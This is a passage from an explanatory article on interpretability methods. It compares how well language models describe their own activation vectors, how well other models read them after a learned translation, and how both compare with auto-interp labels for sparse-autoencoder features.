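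Evidence from outside activation reading is mixed. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested ordinary written explanations from 18 models. In one example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model then predicts the first one's answer for a slightly different patient. If $A_0$ is the second model's accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ its accuracy with it, the score is

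$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

An improvement from 80% to 86% scores 0.3, because the explanation removed 6 of the 20 percentage points of error. The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. In all five families, the model's own explanations scored higher, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This advantage is small, and another model's explanations could provide most of the benefit.

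*Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data to predict how each of them would behave when a prompt changed. Neither model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did. According to Barez and colleagues, other 2026 work on this kind of prediction found that activation-reading tools gave AI agents no advantage over transcripts alone.

A model therefore seems to describe its own vectors better mainly because they are already in a format it can process. This makes it convenient to use, but doesn't make its descriptions more trustworthy than those of another model given a good translation of the vectors.

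### Reading another model's vectors

If format is the main obstacle, a different model should be able to interpret the vectors once it has learned a translation. Ghandeharioun and colleagues found some support for this when they used a fitted matrix and offset to move vectors from Vicuna 7B to Vicuna 13B and saw gains. The same approach was less effective for Pythia, where the smaller model already interpreted the vectors better than the larger one.

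Reading vectors across model families was much harder in a test by Millicent Li and colleagues, who also ran the experiments with invented people. They fine-tuned Ministral 8B to answer questions about Llama 3.1 8B's vectors. Over six kinds of facts, a fine-tuned Llama averaged 64% on its own vectors, while Ministral averaged 8% on them and got none of the currencies right. When they instead injected a single vector without fine-tuning the reader, Llama averaged 12% on its own vectors, and Ministral averaged 8% on Llama's vectors after a learned matrix and offset were applied. The score within Llama had little room to fall because this test used only one pair of layers.

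The later *Universal Activation Verbalizer* shows that this failure can be avoided. Its adapter first learns the translation by reproducing the source text, before the adapter and the second model learn to answer questions. Ministral had no separate translation stage, so its fine-tuning had to teach both skills at once.

On questions about short texts, Qwen3 4B scored 0.274 for word overlap with a reference answer when reading Llama 3.1 8B's vectors, while Llama scored 0.286 reading its own. The gap was somewhat larger for facts, at 0.265 against 0.295. A smaller reader takes less computation to train. Question training took 11.6 GPU-hours per pass through the data with a 4-billion-parameter reader, compared with 26.5 when a 12-billion-parameter model read its own vectors.

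These questions are about the source text, so the results show that a second model can recover what the text said, but not that it can report everything the subject model could.

### Which route to use

Auto-interp is the safer choice for a feature with many activating passages, especially if its meaning depends on spelling or exact wording. A person can check the label against those passages, which isn't possible with a direction alone. Auto-interp is also better if the label will be used to recognise existing texts, since detection scoring tests this.

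Self-description is more useful when passages are scarce, or when someone wants to describe a single activation vector or the difference between two vectors. If labels already exist for part of a large SAE, training a reader on them is probably worthwhile. Belinda Li and colleagues' results suggest that about a thousand labels per layer are enough for a useful start. Accuracy also depends on the layer a feature comes from. With 12,000 training labels, Meng and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter reader matched 48.1% of labels for features from layer 16 but only 24.5% for layer 53. They inject each feature at the layer it came from, so the reader has fewer layers left to process later features.

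For important features, it makes sense to use both methods and test the descriptions with generation and detection scoring. If the descriptions differ, one may be wrong, or one may describe what activates the feature and the other what it represents. Agreement is weaker evidence when the reader learned from auto-interp labels, because both methods can then make the same mistakes.

The results could also change as auto-interp improves. All the labels in these comparisons came from a model summarising passages in one pass. Newer agents propose a label, test it and revise it, so a reader that beats one-pass labels may not beat theirs.
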